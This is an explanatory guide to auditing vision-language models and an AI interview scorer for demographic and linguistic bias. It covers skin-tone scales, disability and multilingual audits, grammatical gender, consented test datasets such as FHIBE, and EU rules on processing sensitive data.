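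The oldest scale in common use is the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick developed in 1975 to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet treatment, not to measure skin tone. It originally had four types, and he later added types V and VI to include more people with Asian, Indian and African heritage. The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk designed for a wider range of people, has ten colour swatches to match against a person's skin.

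Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, compared the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales with colorimeter measurements of skin-surface colour in 64 patients. Of the ten patients with Fitzpatrick type IV, four were white, two were Black, one was Asian, one was American Indian and two were of other races, so the type was a poor guide to race. It was also a poor guide to colour, scoring 10.59 against Monk's 2.70 on an index of how well each scale grouped similar colours, where lower is better. A second index showed weak grouping for both scales.

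The choice of skin-tone scale also affected what a bias test would find. Weir and colleagues ran images of harmless skin lesions through a melanoma classifier, which is not a VLM. Average risk scores were higher at Monk tones 8 and 9, and scores differed more clearly between distant Monk tones than between distant Fitzpatrick types. An auditor who used the Fitzpatrick scale could therefore have underestimated the disparity.

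Monk ratings still depend on lighting and on the rater's background. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports that a person at 10 on the scale can look like a 3 under intense light. Schumann and colleagues found that photographers in India tended to place one person between 3 and 5, while photographers in the US chose 5 to 7. Pooling ratings helped, since the median of 25 ratings per image from five countries fell within one step of Monk's own rating for 18 of the 19 people photographed.

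This result looks more encouraging than the hospital study's, but the two studies tested different things. Schumann and colleagues, who included the scale's creator, Monk, gave trained raters whole pictures and compared their ratings with Monk's. In the hospital study, Cu and colleagues showed raters small patches of skin and compared the ratings with the patients' own. Raters can therefore learn to apply the scale as Monk intended and still disagree with the people in the photographs. Three ratings per image is common, but for difficult images Schumann and colleagues recommend ten, two from each of five geographic regions.

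### Traits that a picture cannot show

Benchmarks often drop traits that have no reliable visual sign. *Melange* omits sexual orientation, nationality, transgender identity and mental health conditions for this reason. Raj and colleagues sorted their identities into those an image can represent, those it can't, and ambiguous cases. Both decisions are sensible for a benchmark made of pictures, but an audit of a hiring system needs to cover these traits too, because applicants may reveal them in what they say or write.

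An auditor can put the trait in the text. For the interview scorer, the auditor could add a sentence about a same-sex partner, a pregnancy or a recent move to the country to an otherwise identical transcript. The auditor could also ask volunteers to report the trait themselves, with a "prefer not to say" option and strict limits on who sees the answers, and then compare their results.

If a trait has a visible marker, the auditor can test the marker, provided the report names it. A test with headscarves shows how a system treats people wearing headscarves, which may differ from how it treats Muslims in general. Neither annotators nor models should guess sexual orientation, gender identity, caste or migration status from a face. The guess would probably be wrong, and a correct guess could endanger the person. An audit can instead check whether the system declines when a user asks it to guess.

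### An audit of disability

Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, show how an auditor can add a neglected category by naming it in the prompt. They took 200 synthetic images of people at work and in everyday life from an existing dataset, balanced by race and gender. Each of 15 VLMs first described every image in response to a neutral prompt, "Describe the person in the image." It then described each image nine more times, with an added clause asking it to consider that the person might have a certain kind of disability, such as one affecting vision, hearing, mobility, learning or mental health. This produced 2,000 descriptions per model, and 1,800 pairs that each matched a neutral description with a disability description of the same image.

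A language model then read each pair, without seeing the image, and judged whether the second description added unsupported claims. For example, if the prompt mentioned a mental health disorder, the second description might call a person working quietly at a desk "withdrawn and tense". The judge also recorded pity, stereotypes of inspiration and refusals to describe the person. The table gives results for five of the models, including the rate of unsupported claims after the researchers told the models to be factual and avoid assumptions.

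| Model | Unsupported claims | Refusals | Unsupported claims after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.3% | 0.2% | 31.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76.3% | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 41.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o had a low rate of unsupported claims but refused far more often, and a refusal is little help to a blind user who needs a description. Open stereotyping was rarer, at no more than 10.3% for any model. A single figure for "disability" would have hidden a large difference between types of disability. The average rate of unsupported claims was 72.6% for sensory processing and cognitive disorders, such as autism, and 23.4% for genetic and developmental ones.

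The neutral prompt has no added clause, so some of the change may come simply from asking the model to consider something about the person. An auditor should add a control, such as "considering they may be left-handed", to measure that effect before copying the design. The human check of the judge covered only 120 responses, all about vision impairment. The abstract refers to annotators with lived experience of disability, but the appendix describes one who had worked with accessibility technology and one sighted language-technology practitioner. An audit for a real deployment should pay disabled people to set the criteria and check the results.

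### Whether categories entrench what they measure

Sorting people into fixed groups can itself do harm. If a dataset records only men and women, developers will correct errors for those two groups, and nobody will see how the system treats non-binary people. Labelling faces by race suggests that a camera can detect race, and a company could use the same labels to train a system that sorts people by race. Ghosh and Wilson add that work on a few familiar categories can widen the gap between the groups that benefit and those left out, such as people from oppressed castes.

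But dropping the categories would not remove the disparities. Ghosh and Wilson cite a Los Angeles County system for assessing homeless people, which systematically rated white adults as more vulnerable than Black or Latino adults, and therefore in greater need of permanent housing. They argue that removing race from the data would not have solved this, because race had already shaped the applicants' lives and therefore the rest of their applications. Finding the disparity also required comparing the ratings by race.

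A partial alternative is to derive the categories from the data. *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025) used a language model to suggest attributes from image captions, which can reveal biases that nobody thought to list. An auditor could use this method to extend a fixed list of categories but not to replace it, because a court or regulator will ask about named groups. The objection is strongest against labels that are later used in a product. The auditor can reduce that risk by keeping the labels out of the developers' training data, letting people describe themselves in their own words, and reviewing the list at each new audit.

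### A category table for the interview scorer

The table applies these choices to the retail chain's scorer in the UK. It covers all nine characteristics in the Equality Act and adds five categories drawn from known harms and from applicants. "Volunteers" are people who have agreed to record test interviews.

| Category | Reason to include it | Label | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Law | Self-reported | Compare pass rates |
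| Race | Law | Self-reported, using UK census groups | Compare pass rates |
| Skin tone | Known camera problems | Perceived, on the Monk scale, with ten ratings | Compare scores under the same lighting |
| Age | Law | Self-reported, in years | Compare pass rates by decade |
| Disability | Law, known harms and applicants | Self-reported, by type | Record volunteers who stammer, are partially sighted or have facial paralysis |
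| Religion or belief | Law | Self-reported, with visible dress recorded separately | Compare volunteers with and without religious dress who give the same answers |
| Pregnancy and maternity | Law | Self-reported only | Mention a pregnancy in the transcript |
| Gender reassignment | Law | Voluntary self-report only | Mention a transition in the transcript, and invite trans and non-binary volunteers |
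| Sexual orientation | Law | Voluntary self-report only | Mention a same-sex partner in the transcript |
| Marriage and civil partnership | Law | Self-reported | Mention a spouse in the transcript |
| Accent and first language | Known transcript errors | Self-reported | Compare transcript errors, then pass rates |
| Body size | Stereotypes found in *VIGNETTE* | Perceived, by several raters | Compare volunteers who give the same answers |
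| Caste | Applicants, and a possible claim under ethnic origin | Voluntary self-report only | Change the surname in the transcript |
| Class | Applicants | Self-reported parental occupation | Compare pass rates |

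## Choosing languages and cultural settings

The language of a test can change its result even when the images stay the same. After deciding which groups to compare, an auditor still has to choose the languages of the prompts, the answers and any text in the images, and which places' stereotypes to test for.

### Why an audit in English does not carry over

English speakers can mention a doctor without revealing the doctor's sex. In German, a male doctor is an *Arzt* and a female doctor an *Ärztin*, and speakers have traditionally used the masculine form for mixed groups too. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) describes keeping the English ambiguity in such languages as a challenge for translation systems. Finnish causes the opposite problem, because its pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she". An English test pair such as "he is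 a nurse" and "she is a nurse" therefore becomes two identical sentences.

Models also train on far less text in some languages than in others. About 42.6% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is in English and 0.01% is in Swahili (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026, *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*), although more than 100 million people speak Swahili.

Developers do most of their safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of research on text models, concludes that this training does not transfer reliably. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the internal signal that accompanies a text model's refusals in English. When harmful requests were in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, less than 10% of that signal remained for most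 pairs of language and model.

Stereotypes differ from place to place. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) points out that the standard English bias tests use US social categories, but a test for India has to distinguish Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, Shudra and Dalit people, who are each stereotyped differently.

### An audit of multilingual CLIP models

*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) audits four multilingual contrastive models in ten languages. M-CLIP has a text encoder trained to reproduce CLIP's English representations from translated captions. NLLB-CLIP uses the text encoder of a translation model that covers about 200 languages. CAPIVARA-CLIP was trained on machine-written captions translated into languages such as Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa. The fourth model is a debiased version of SigLIP-2.

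The researchers treated English, Spanish and French as high-resource languages, and Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa as low-resource ones. They also compared languages with strong grammatical gender (Spanish, French and Slovenian) with languages that have none (Turkish, Farsi and Finnish). These groupings are imperfect because Portuguese and Hindi also have grammatical gender.

The researchers used about 10,950 portraits from the FairFace dataset, balanced across two genders and seven racial categories, and 4,934 from the PATA dataset. The prompts covered crime, "communion" (warmth and trustworthiness) and "agency" (power and status). For each prompt, the researchers averaged the similarity scores of each group's portraits. They calculated a skew for each pair of groups by dividing the gap between the two averages by the smaller average.

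This measure can exaggerate a gap when its denominator, the lower average, is small. Averages of 0.30 and 0.22 give a skew of 0.36, but averages of 0.10 and 0.02, which are just as far apart, give a skew of 4. NLLB-CLIP's racial skew on crime in Finnish was above 17 on both image sets, which may reflect a tiny denominator more than an unusually strong stereotype.

Al Sahili and colleagues reached these conclusions:

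- Every multilingual model had more gender skew than its English-only baseline.
- CAPIVARA-CLIP had its largest biases in the low-resource languages it was meant to serve.
- Languages with strong grammatical gender magnified every type of bias.
- NLLB-CLIP and SigLIP-2, which share one text encoder across languages, carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. More loosely connected designs largely avoided this.
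- Debiased SigLIP-2 had less skew on agency and communion, but it kept the English model's crime associations and strengthened them in Xhosa.

The numbers behind some of these conclusions are unreliable. In a preprint covering the first three models, Al Sahili and colleagues gave averages in the text that do not match their per-language results.

| Model and languages | Average gender skew on crime, as stated in the text | Average calculated from the FairFace results |
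|---|---|---|
| CAPIVARA-CLIP in Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa | 1.66 | 0.61 |
| NLLB-CLIP in Spanish, French and Slovenian | 2.82 | 0.83 |
| NLLB-CLIP in Turkish, Farsi and Finnish | 3.11 | 0.32 |

The PATA results give even lower averages. The text also reports NLLB-CLIP's gender skew on crime in English as 2.58, eleven times the original CLIP's 0.23, but the detailed results list 2.58 as a racial skew and give the gender skew as 0.07, below CLIP's. The published version keeps the conclusions about multilingual training and shared encoders, but an auditor should treat them as hypotheses to test.

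Bias in one model can vary greatly between languages. On FairFace, NLLB-CLIP's gender skew on crime ranged from 0.02 in Xhosa to 2.12 in Slovenian. CAPIVARA-CLIP's was highest in Xhosa on both image sets, at 1.22 and 1.20, but in Hindi it was 0.16 and 0.03, well below its English scores of 1.00 and 0.92. So the label "low-resource" is too broad to predict in which languages a model will show strong bias.

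Translation may also have affected the results. OpenAI's o3 model translated the prompts, and the preprint's methods section mentions checks on only a few of them. In Spanish, "a sincere person" became *una persona sincera*, which is grammatically feminine whoever is in the picture.

### Tests of generative models in several languages

*LinguaMark* (Raval, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) tested generative VLMs on 6,875 image-text pairs in 11 languages, covering five social attributes. Closed models such as GPT-4o generally scored best overall on bias, relevance and faithfulness to the image, while the open model Qwen2.5 performed well in several languages. In *HumaniBench* (2025), which also used 11 languages, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 64.6% in its best language to 58.1% in its worst, and Gemini 2.0's from 64.4% to 58.0%. An audit needs to measure these accuracy gaps, which affect the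 person asking the question, as well as stereotypes, which affect the person in the picture.

Newer models can still answer differently depending on the language of the question. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose between objects in the same image. Kimi-k2.5 chose a green star 50 times out of 50 when asked in Chinese, but 38 out of 50 in English. A preference for stars is harmless, but an auditor should check whether choices between people also change with the language.

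Much of the evidence about particular regions comes from text-only models, and it often shows more bias in languages other than English. *BharatBBQ* (Tomar, 2025) adapted an English test to India, with 49,108 questions in each of eight languages, and often found more bias in Indian languages than in English. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found larger gender disparities in Persian than in English in all four models tested. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), the average gender bias of 11 models was 0.154 in Mandarin and 0.079 in English. Across all the demographic categories in that study, the bias was in the same direction in both languages in nine of 15 scenarios and in opposite directions in three. The other three showed no bias in either language.

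But an auditor can't assume English is the best case. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 produced stereotypes at almost the same overall rate in both languages, 43.4% in English and 44.8% in Swahili. On race and ethnicity, its rate was higher in Swahili, at 51.2% compared with 39.2% in English.

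Refusals may explain much of that rise. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. The reported statistics imply 600 race prompts in each language. If the refusals were counted as free of stereotypes, excluding them raises the English rate to about 47% and shrinks the gap from 12 points to about 4.

A low bias score can also mean that a model barely understands the language. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested older language models on stereotypes about people in Goa, India. On caste, all five models favoured the stereotype more than half the time in English, but several scored near or below 50% in Konkani, the local language. One possible reason is that the models rarely saw local caste names, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, in training. Two of the models were close to guessing on Konkani in general, so their bias scores in that language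 are weak evidence of how biased they are.

### Translated stereotypes and local ones

A translated list lets an auditor compare languages item by item. For example, *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes MBBQ, which asks models matching questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. But a translated list can only test for stereotypes that someone thought of in the original language, some of which may mean nothing to local people.

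Collecting stereotypes locally takes more work. *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people by telephone in native languages in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Telephoning suited cultures with strong oral traditions, and the researchers balanced the sample across ethnic and demographic groups so that one group's views of its neighbours would not dominate. They collected 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 across 15 native languages. In India, *FairI Tales* (2025) drew on sociologists and more than 1,800 expert-verified topics to write over 20,000 scenarios about caste, religion, region and tribe. The 14 text models it tested showed bias against marginalised groups.

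An auditor should use both a shared core of translated items to compare languages and local items to judge whether the system is acceptable in each place. A model that passes the translated items in Nairobi but repeats a Kenyan ethnic stereotype has failed there.

### When grammar looks like bias

Suppose an auditor tests an image search tool for a German publisher. For each occupation, the test library contains photographs of 50 men and 50 women with matching clothes and backgrounds, and the tool returns the 50 best matches. The English prompt "a photo of a doctor" returns 26 men, or 52%. Translation software turns the prompt into *ein Foto eines Arztes*, which returns 40 men, or 80%. The translation changed a neutral word into a masculine one, so the higher share of men may not be due to a stronger stereotype about doctors in German.

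To separate the two explanations, the auditor tests the masculine form, the feminine form and a pair form ("an *Arzt* or an *Ärztin*"), and adds a second occupation. The table shows invented results for the share of men returned.

| Occupation | Masculine form | Feminine form | Average of the two | Pair form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor (*Arzt*, *Ärztin*) | 80% | 20% | 50% | 52% |
| Engineer (*Ingenieur*, *Ingenieurin*) | 90% | 40% | 65% | 66% |

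If the masculine and feminine forms shift the results equally in opposite directions, averaging them cancels the effect of grammar. "Doctor" then shows no lean towards men, and "engineer" shows a lean of 15 points. But the shifts may not be equal, because *Arzt can* refer to any doctor and *Ärztin* only to a woman, so the auditor should also compare the occupations within each form. "Engineer" returns 10 points more men than "doctor" in the masculine and 20 points more in the feminine, and grammatical gender can't explain either difference. The pair form gives a similar result, though the auditor should try it in both orders.

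*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites research finding that the gender bias standard tests measure in German comes more from grammatical gender marking than from social stereotypes. Grammar also affects how people read. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which French and German readers took masculine plurals to mean men even for jobs they associated with women, while English readers followed the stereotype of each job.

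Skewed results can harm people even when grammar is the cause. A picture editor who types *Arzt* still gets 80% men. The provider could fix this by automatically searching for both the masculine and feminine forms, but trying to remove a stereotype about doctors would miss the cause. Hiring tools also need to be checked for differences between the two forms. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) presents test sets with masculine and feminine job titles in four languages and compares the rankings that each form produced. Every text model tested showed some gender bias.

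### Choosing the languages and writing the tests

An auditor should first list the languages in which operators write prompts and read results, and the languages of the people the system will judge. Operators of the retail chain's interview scorer work only in English, but the candidates' languages include Polish, Romanian, Panjabi and Urdu, which are among the most common main languages in England and Wales after English.

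The audit should include at least one language with little training data and one with grammatical gender, even if it would otherwise leave them out. For the chain, Polish covers grammatical gender. A man says *pracowałem* for "I worked" and a woman says *pracowałam*, so a transcript can reveal an applicant's sex without a name or a face. Panjabi has less training data than English and is written in two main scripts, Gurmukhi in India and Shahmukhi in Pakistan. Each added language multiplies the number of combinations to test, so the auditor should start with the languages most common among applicants.

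Native speakers should write each prompt from a description of what it is meant to test. When Zhang and colleagues relied on Google Translate, Swahili speakers found systematic errors, including "Msikh" for a Sikh person where they expected "Mkalasinga". The writers should also speak the right dialect. The annotator guidelines for *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) show the same sentence about women in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, with a different word for "women" in each.

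A second translator who has not seen the original should then translate each prompt back into English. Back-translation catches changes in meaning but can miss changes in grammar, because *Arzt* comes back as "doctor" and looks correct. Other native speakers should therefore say what kind of person each prompt brings to mind.

Before measuring bias, the auditor should check that the model understands the language by asking simple questions about the images. Some questions should use negation, since VLMs tend to choose captions that mention an object even when the correct caption says it is absent. *Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models* provides a human-checked test of this problem in seven languages. If another model does the scoring, native speakers should check that too. When Zhang and colleagues tested their judge model on spotting signs of stress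 in social media posts, its accuracy was 90.3% in English and 82.3% in Swahili.

Text inside images needs its own test. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) cites evidence that VLMs understand non-English text in images less well, and that some answer in English whatever the language of the question. For the interview scorer, an auditor could show the same applicant in front of the same certificate written in English, Polish or Urdu. To test mixed-language input, the auditor could replace one English phrase in a transcript with its Panjabi equivalent, or pair an English prompt with answers in Polish. If the score changes more than it does when the auditor repeats an identical input, the language is affecting the score.

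### What legally required audits cover

New York City's Local Law 144 requires hiring audits to report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not require results by language, so an employer can comply without testing how a tool treats applicants who speak Spanish or Chinese. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to account for the geographical setting in their data, but it does not list languages to test.

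Treating a language poorly can still break discrimination law. In the UK, race includes nationality and national origin, so a scorer that marked down applicants for Polish-accented English could expose the chain to a claim of indirect race discrimination. The audit report should therefore name every language and dialect the auditor tested, and any that applicants use but the auditor did not test.

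## Obtaining test images lawfully and with consent

After choosing categories and languages, an auditor needs pictures of people to test the system on. An audit can wrong those people even if it makes the system fairer for everyone else.

### Harm to the people in the pictures

IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from a million photographs that people had uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr. The dataset was meant to help researchers reduce racial and other biases in face recognition. GeekWire reported in *Amazon and Microsoft deny using Flickr pics for facial recognition* that two Chicago-area men sued Amazon and Microsoft for downloading it. The men sued under an Illinois law that protects biometric data, although they had shared their photographs under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse.

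Amazon and Microsoft won lawsuits over Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to reduce bias, without a trial in October 2022, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that Google won a similar case and that the suits against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement. Google then settled an amended suit, as Biometric Update reported in *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. The companies mostly won, but the litigation took years. A Creative Commons licence covers copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and doesn't show that the person in the picture consented.

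Scraping, or automatically copying material from websites, can also collect much more than faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined CommonPool, a scraped dataset for training models, and found CVs with names and contact details, government ID numbers, and credit card numbers with their security codes. Almost all of these count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). California's privacy law also covers inferences, so even a guess at someone's age or occupation from a photograph can be personal information.

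Guessed labels can hurt people directly. An annotator who labels a trans woman "male" misgenders her in a record that other researchers may copy for years. Even correct labels can expose people to discrimination if a dataset links their faces to a disability, a pregnancy or their pronouns.

### What an ethics board should ask

An ethical review of the audit itself is separate from the review of the system's use. A board should ask at least these questions:

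- Did the people in the images agree to this use? Someone who posts a holiday photograph online has not agreed to appear in a test of a hiring tool.
- Could they refuse freely? A job applicant may fear that saying no will cost them the job.
- Who labels their race, gender or disability, and can they decline to answer?
- Does the audit need every trait it collects, and who will see the labels?
- What will the auditor ask the system about them? Some tests ask a model what crime a real volunteer has committed, and volunteers should know this before they agree.
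- Do participants and annotators receive fair pay?
- How can people withdraw, and what can nobody undo afterwards?
- Could synthetic images, or fewer people, answer the question just as well?

Many company audits never go before an ethics board because no law requires it, and companies have little reason to volunteer for a review that could delay a launch. In the US, federal rules mainly cover research that the government funds or regulates. They define research as work meant to produce generalisable knowledge, so a company that tests its own product can call the work quality control. The rules cover existing records about identifiable people only if the information is private, so a test on public photographs may fall outside them.

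Under US rules, review boards should not weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, even in a full review. A board could therefore approve a careful test of an honesty detector on willing volunteers without considering whether anyone should use such a detector.

### FHIBE, a test set built on consent

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a practical example of collecting test images with consent. To build it, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI collected 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas (*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants reported their own pronouns, ancestry, age and skin tone, and described their hair, pose and surroundings. Annotators marked the outlines of faces and bodies.

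An outside ethics board approved Sony's FHIBE project before image collection began. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that Sony also carried out a privacy impact assessment and an internal ethics review. Participants learned beforehand that strangers might misuse their pictures, for example to make deepfakes. Sony required its suppliers to pay participants at least the local minimum wage for their time, and the median payment was 12 times that minimum.

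Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony then publishes a new version of the dataset without their images, replacing them with similar ones where possible, and tells users to delete the old version. Withdrawal can't undo publications or software already derived from the data.

The team also collected traits including disability, pregnancy, height and weight, but publishes only overall totals for these. This protects participants but prevents outside auditors from using FHIBE to compare disabled and non-disabled people. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader explains that the team asked for pronouns because people share them publicly more often than their gender identity or sex. The team left out children because of concerns about their privacy and rights.

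FHIBE also excludes people who failed an English test and residents of mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. The four US states have strict privacy or biometric laws, which probably explains their exclusion. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, and older people are underrepresented.

#### Fraud and cost

Sony's suppliers delivered 28,703 images. The team rejected 5,855 over consent or copyright forms, and later removed 3,848 because the people who submitted them might not be the people pictured. It then searched online for pictures of 400 of the 2,017 remaining people, found 14 of them (3.5%), and removed those 14. At the same rate, about 57 of the 1,617 people it did not check this way would have pictures online. Some may have submitted their own pictures, but others may never have agreed to take part. Suppliers had offered more money for groups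 that were hard to recruit, which gave people more reason to send in someone else's photographs.

Collecting the images cost about $308,500. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000.

| Cost in US dollars | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collection, per image collected | 308,500 ÷ 28,703 | 10.75 |
| Collection, per image kept | 308,500 ÷ 10,318 | 29.90 |
| Collection and fixed costs, per image kept | 758,500 ÷ 10,318 | about 74 |

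The true cost was higher, since these figures exclude the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers over two to three years. A small employer could not repeat the project, but it can use FHIBE for free if the terms of use allow its audit.

Hutiri and Hoag explain that those terms forbid using FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition, or certain high-risk tools for work, education and immigration. The retail chain may therefore be unable to audit its interview scorer with FHIBE. An auditor who ignored the terms would use people's faces for a purpose they had not agreed to.

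### What FHIBE revealed about two older models

Xiang and colleagues tested two VLMs, CLIP (2021) and BLIP-2 (2023), so their results are poor evidence about the systems that companies buy today. When CLIP chose from a list of gender-related descriptions, it gave a gender-neutral one to 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of people who use "she". It often misgendered people whose hairstyles did not fit gender stereotypes, such as men with long hair.

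CLIP also linked people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes, and people of African or Asian ancestry with rural ones. This may partly reflect where participants took their photographs. But when the researchers covered the person with a black mask, CLIP recognised indoor scenes more accurately and outdoor scenes less accurately. This suggests that CLIP associated the presence of a person with being outdoors. The effect was strongest for people of African ancestry.

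BLIP-2 answered written questions about the images. When asked why someone was likeable, it often gave reasons such as "because she is a woman". When asked about occupations, it sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief", and these answers varied with the person's pronouns and ancestry. When asked what crime the person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". The researchers had selected the prompts that BLIP-2 answered most often, so the results do not show how often it gives such answers in ordinary use.

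Newer models have shown disparities too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, edited only the faces in photographs of people at work, so the clothes and background stayed the same. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models had to pick the higher earner from two versions of a photograph, they tended to choose men.

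### Why two datasets disagreed about skin tone

Person detectors, which find people in a picture, were more accurate for people with darker skin when tested on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin when tested on FACET. These detectors are not VLMs, but the results of a VLM audit can also depend on which image set is used.

A confound is something other than the trait under test that differs between the groups and affects the result. Occlusion, where an object or another person hides part of someone's body, can be one. For example, a hypothetical detector might find 98% of fully visible people and 80% of partly hidden people, whatever their skin tone.

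| | Darker skin: fully visible | Darker skin: detected | Lighter skin: fully visible | Lighter skin: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 90% | 96.2% | 70% | 92.6% |
| Dataset B | 70% | 92.6% | 90% | 96.2% |

The detector ignores skin tone, yet the two datasets show gaps of 3.6 points in opposite directions.

Xiang and colleagues found evidence of a similar effect. Annotators had marked body landmarks, such as elbows and knees, in every FHIBE image, and one detector, Faster R-CNN, did better when more landmarks were visible. Among images with many visible landmarks, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone, so most of the gap probably came from images where part of the body was hidden. But this subset was smaller, which makes a real difference harder to detect, so some effect of skin tone may remain. FHIBE also uses self-reported skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale,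 whereas FACET uses observers' ratings on the Monk scale.

An auditor who relied on either dataset alone could have told the developer to fix the wrong problem. For example, adding training images of one skin tone might do little to improve a detector that has trouble detecting people whose bodies are hidden from view.

### Four sources of test images

An auditor can use scraped photographs, photographs from people who gave consent, records from the system's real use (deployment records), or synthetic images.

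| Source | Realism | Confounds | Legal risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped | High, with varied scenes | Many, such as objects that go with gender | High, because the subjects did not consent | Large, but often from rich countries and with guessed labels |
| Consented | Fairly high, but poses are often simple | Some, which detailed labels can help to find | Low if the audit stays within the agreed terms | Limited by cost, and by withheld traits |
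| Deployment records | Highest for the use under audit | Many, since real applicants differ in other ways too | High unless the law allows the reuse | Only people who used the system, with few from small groups |
| Synthetic | Lowest | Fewest if only one trait changes, but generators add their own stereotypes | Usually low for the people tested, since they don't exist | Almost any visible combination |

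Scraped photographs can distort bias measurements even when they look natural. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) studied four benchmarks of real photographs. Simple classifiers predicted the gender label correctly 71–81% of the time from a list of the objects in each picture, compared with 50% by chance. On one benchmark, slightly blurring the backgrounds changed the measured gender bias of the model LLaVA-OneVision by 166%. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting each bias score together with how much it changes after such edits. Scraped test images may also have been in a model's training data, which can make its results look better than they would be on new people.

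Image sets collected with consent reduce these problems but tend to be easier for models. FHIBE scores 70 on a measure of visual variety, against 94 for FACET and 151 for MIAP, another benchmark whose subjects did not consent. Many models performed better on FHIBE than on web-scraped sets, so a good result on FHIBE may not hold for messier pictures.

The best consented set depends on the task. Casual Conversations v2, a set of 26,467 videos from Meta, would suit the interview scorer better than FHIBE's full-body photographs, if its licence allowed the use. It scores only 42 for variety because people mostly sit indoors and face the camera, as they do in a video interview. Its 5,567 participants, from seven countries, reported their age, gender, language and disability status.

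Of the four sources, only deployment records can show who was denied an interview. But applicants supplied their videos to get a job, not to take part in a study.

Synthetic images are useful for tests that change one trait at a time. *StylisticBias* (2026) used them to avoid privacy and consent problems and to keep the pose, lighting and background as constant as possible. It acknowledges that the results may not apply to real photographs. Synthetic images also make large tests affordable. Rezaei and colleagues produced 126,400 images for *Melange*, about 12 times as many as in FHIBE. But image generators are usually trained on scraped photographs, so synthetic images don't remove the consent problem entirely.

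For the interview scorer, the auditor could start with synthetic applicants to look for causes, then record consenting volunteers to check whether the effects appear with real people. The auditor could then use deployment records to check whether those effects change who gets an interview, but the chain would need a lawful way to learn each applicant's ethnicity, religion or disability.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

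The GDPR generally forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Explicit consent is one exception. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026, allows another exception for finding and correcting bias. Age and sex are not special categories, so an audit that compares only men and women, or only age groups, does not need an exception.

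The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These additional organisations may use it only for biases likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

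The European Commission first proposed that the processing need only be "necessary". The EU's two data protection bodies objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) and asked for the original Act's stricter test, "strictly necessary". The Council and Parliament also insisted on that test, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The table shows how the chain might meet each condition if it used the scorer in Ireland, where the AI Act applies.

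| Condition | What the chain might do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Test synthetic applicants first, then explain why they can't show which real applicants lose interviews |
| Limits on reuse, strong security and measures such as pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes, and keep the labels out of the recruiters' software |
| Controlled and documented access | Let two named analysts open the file, and log each use |
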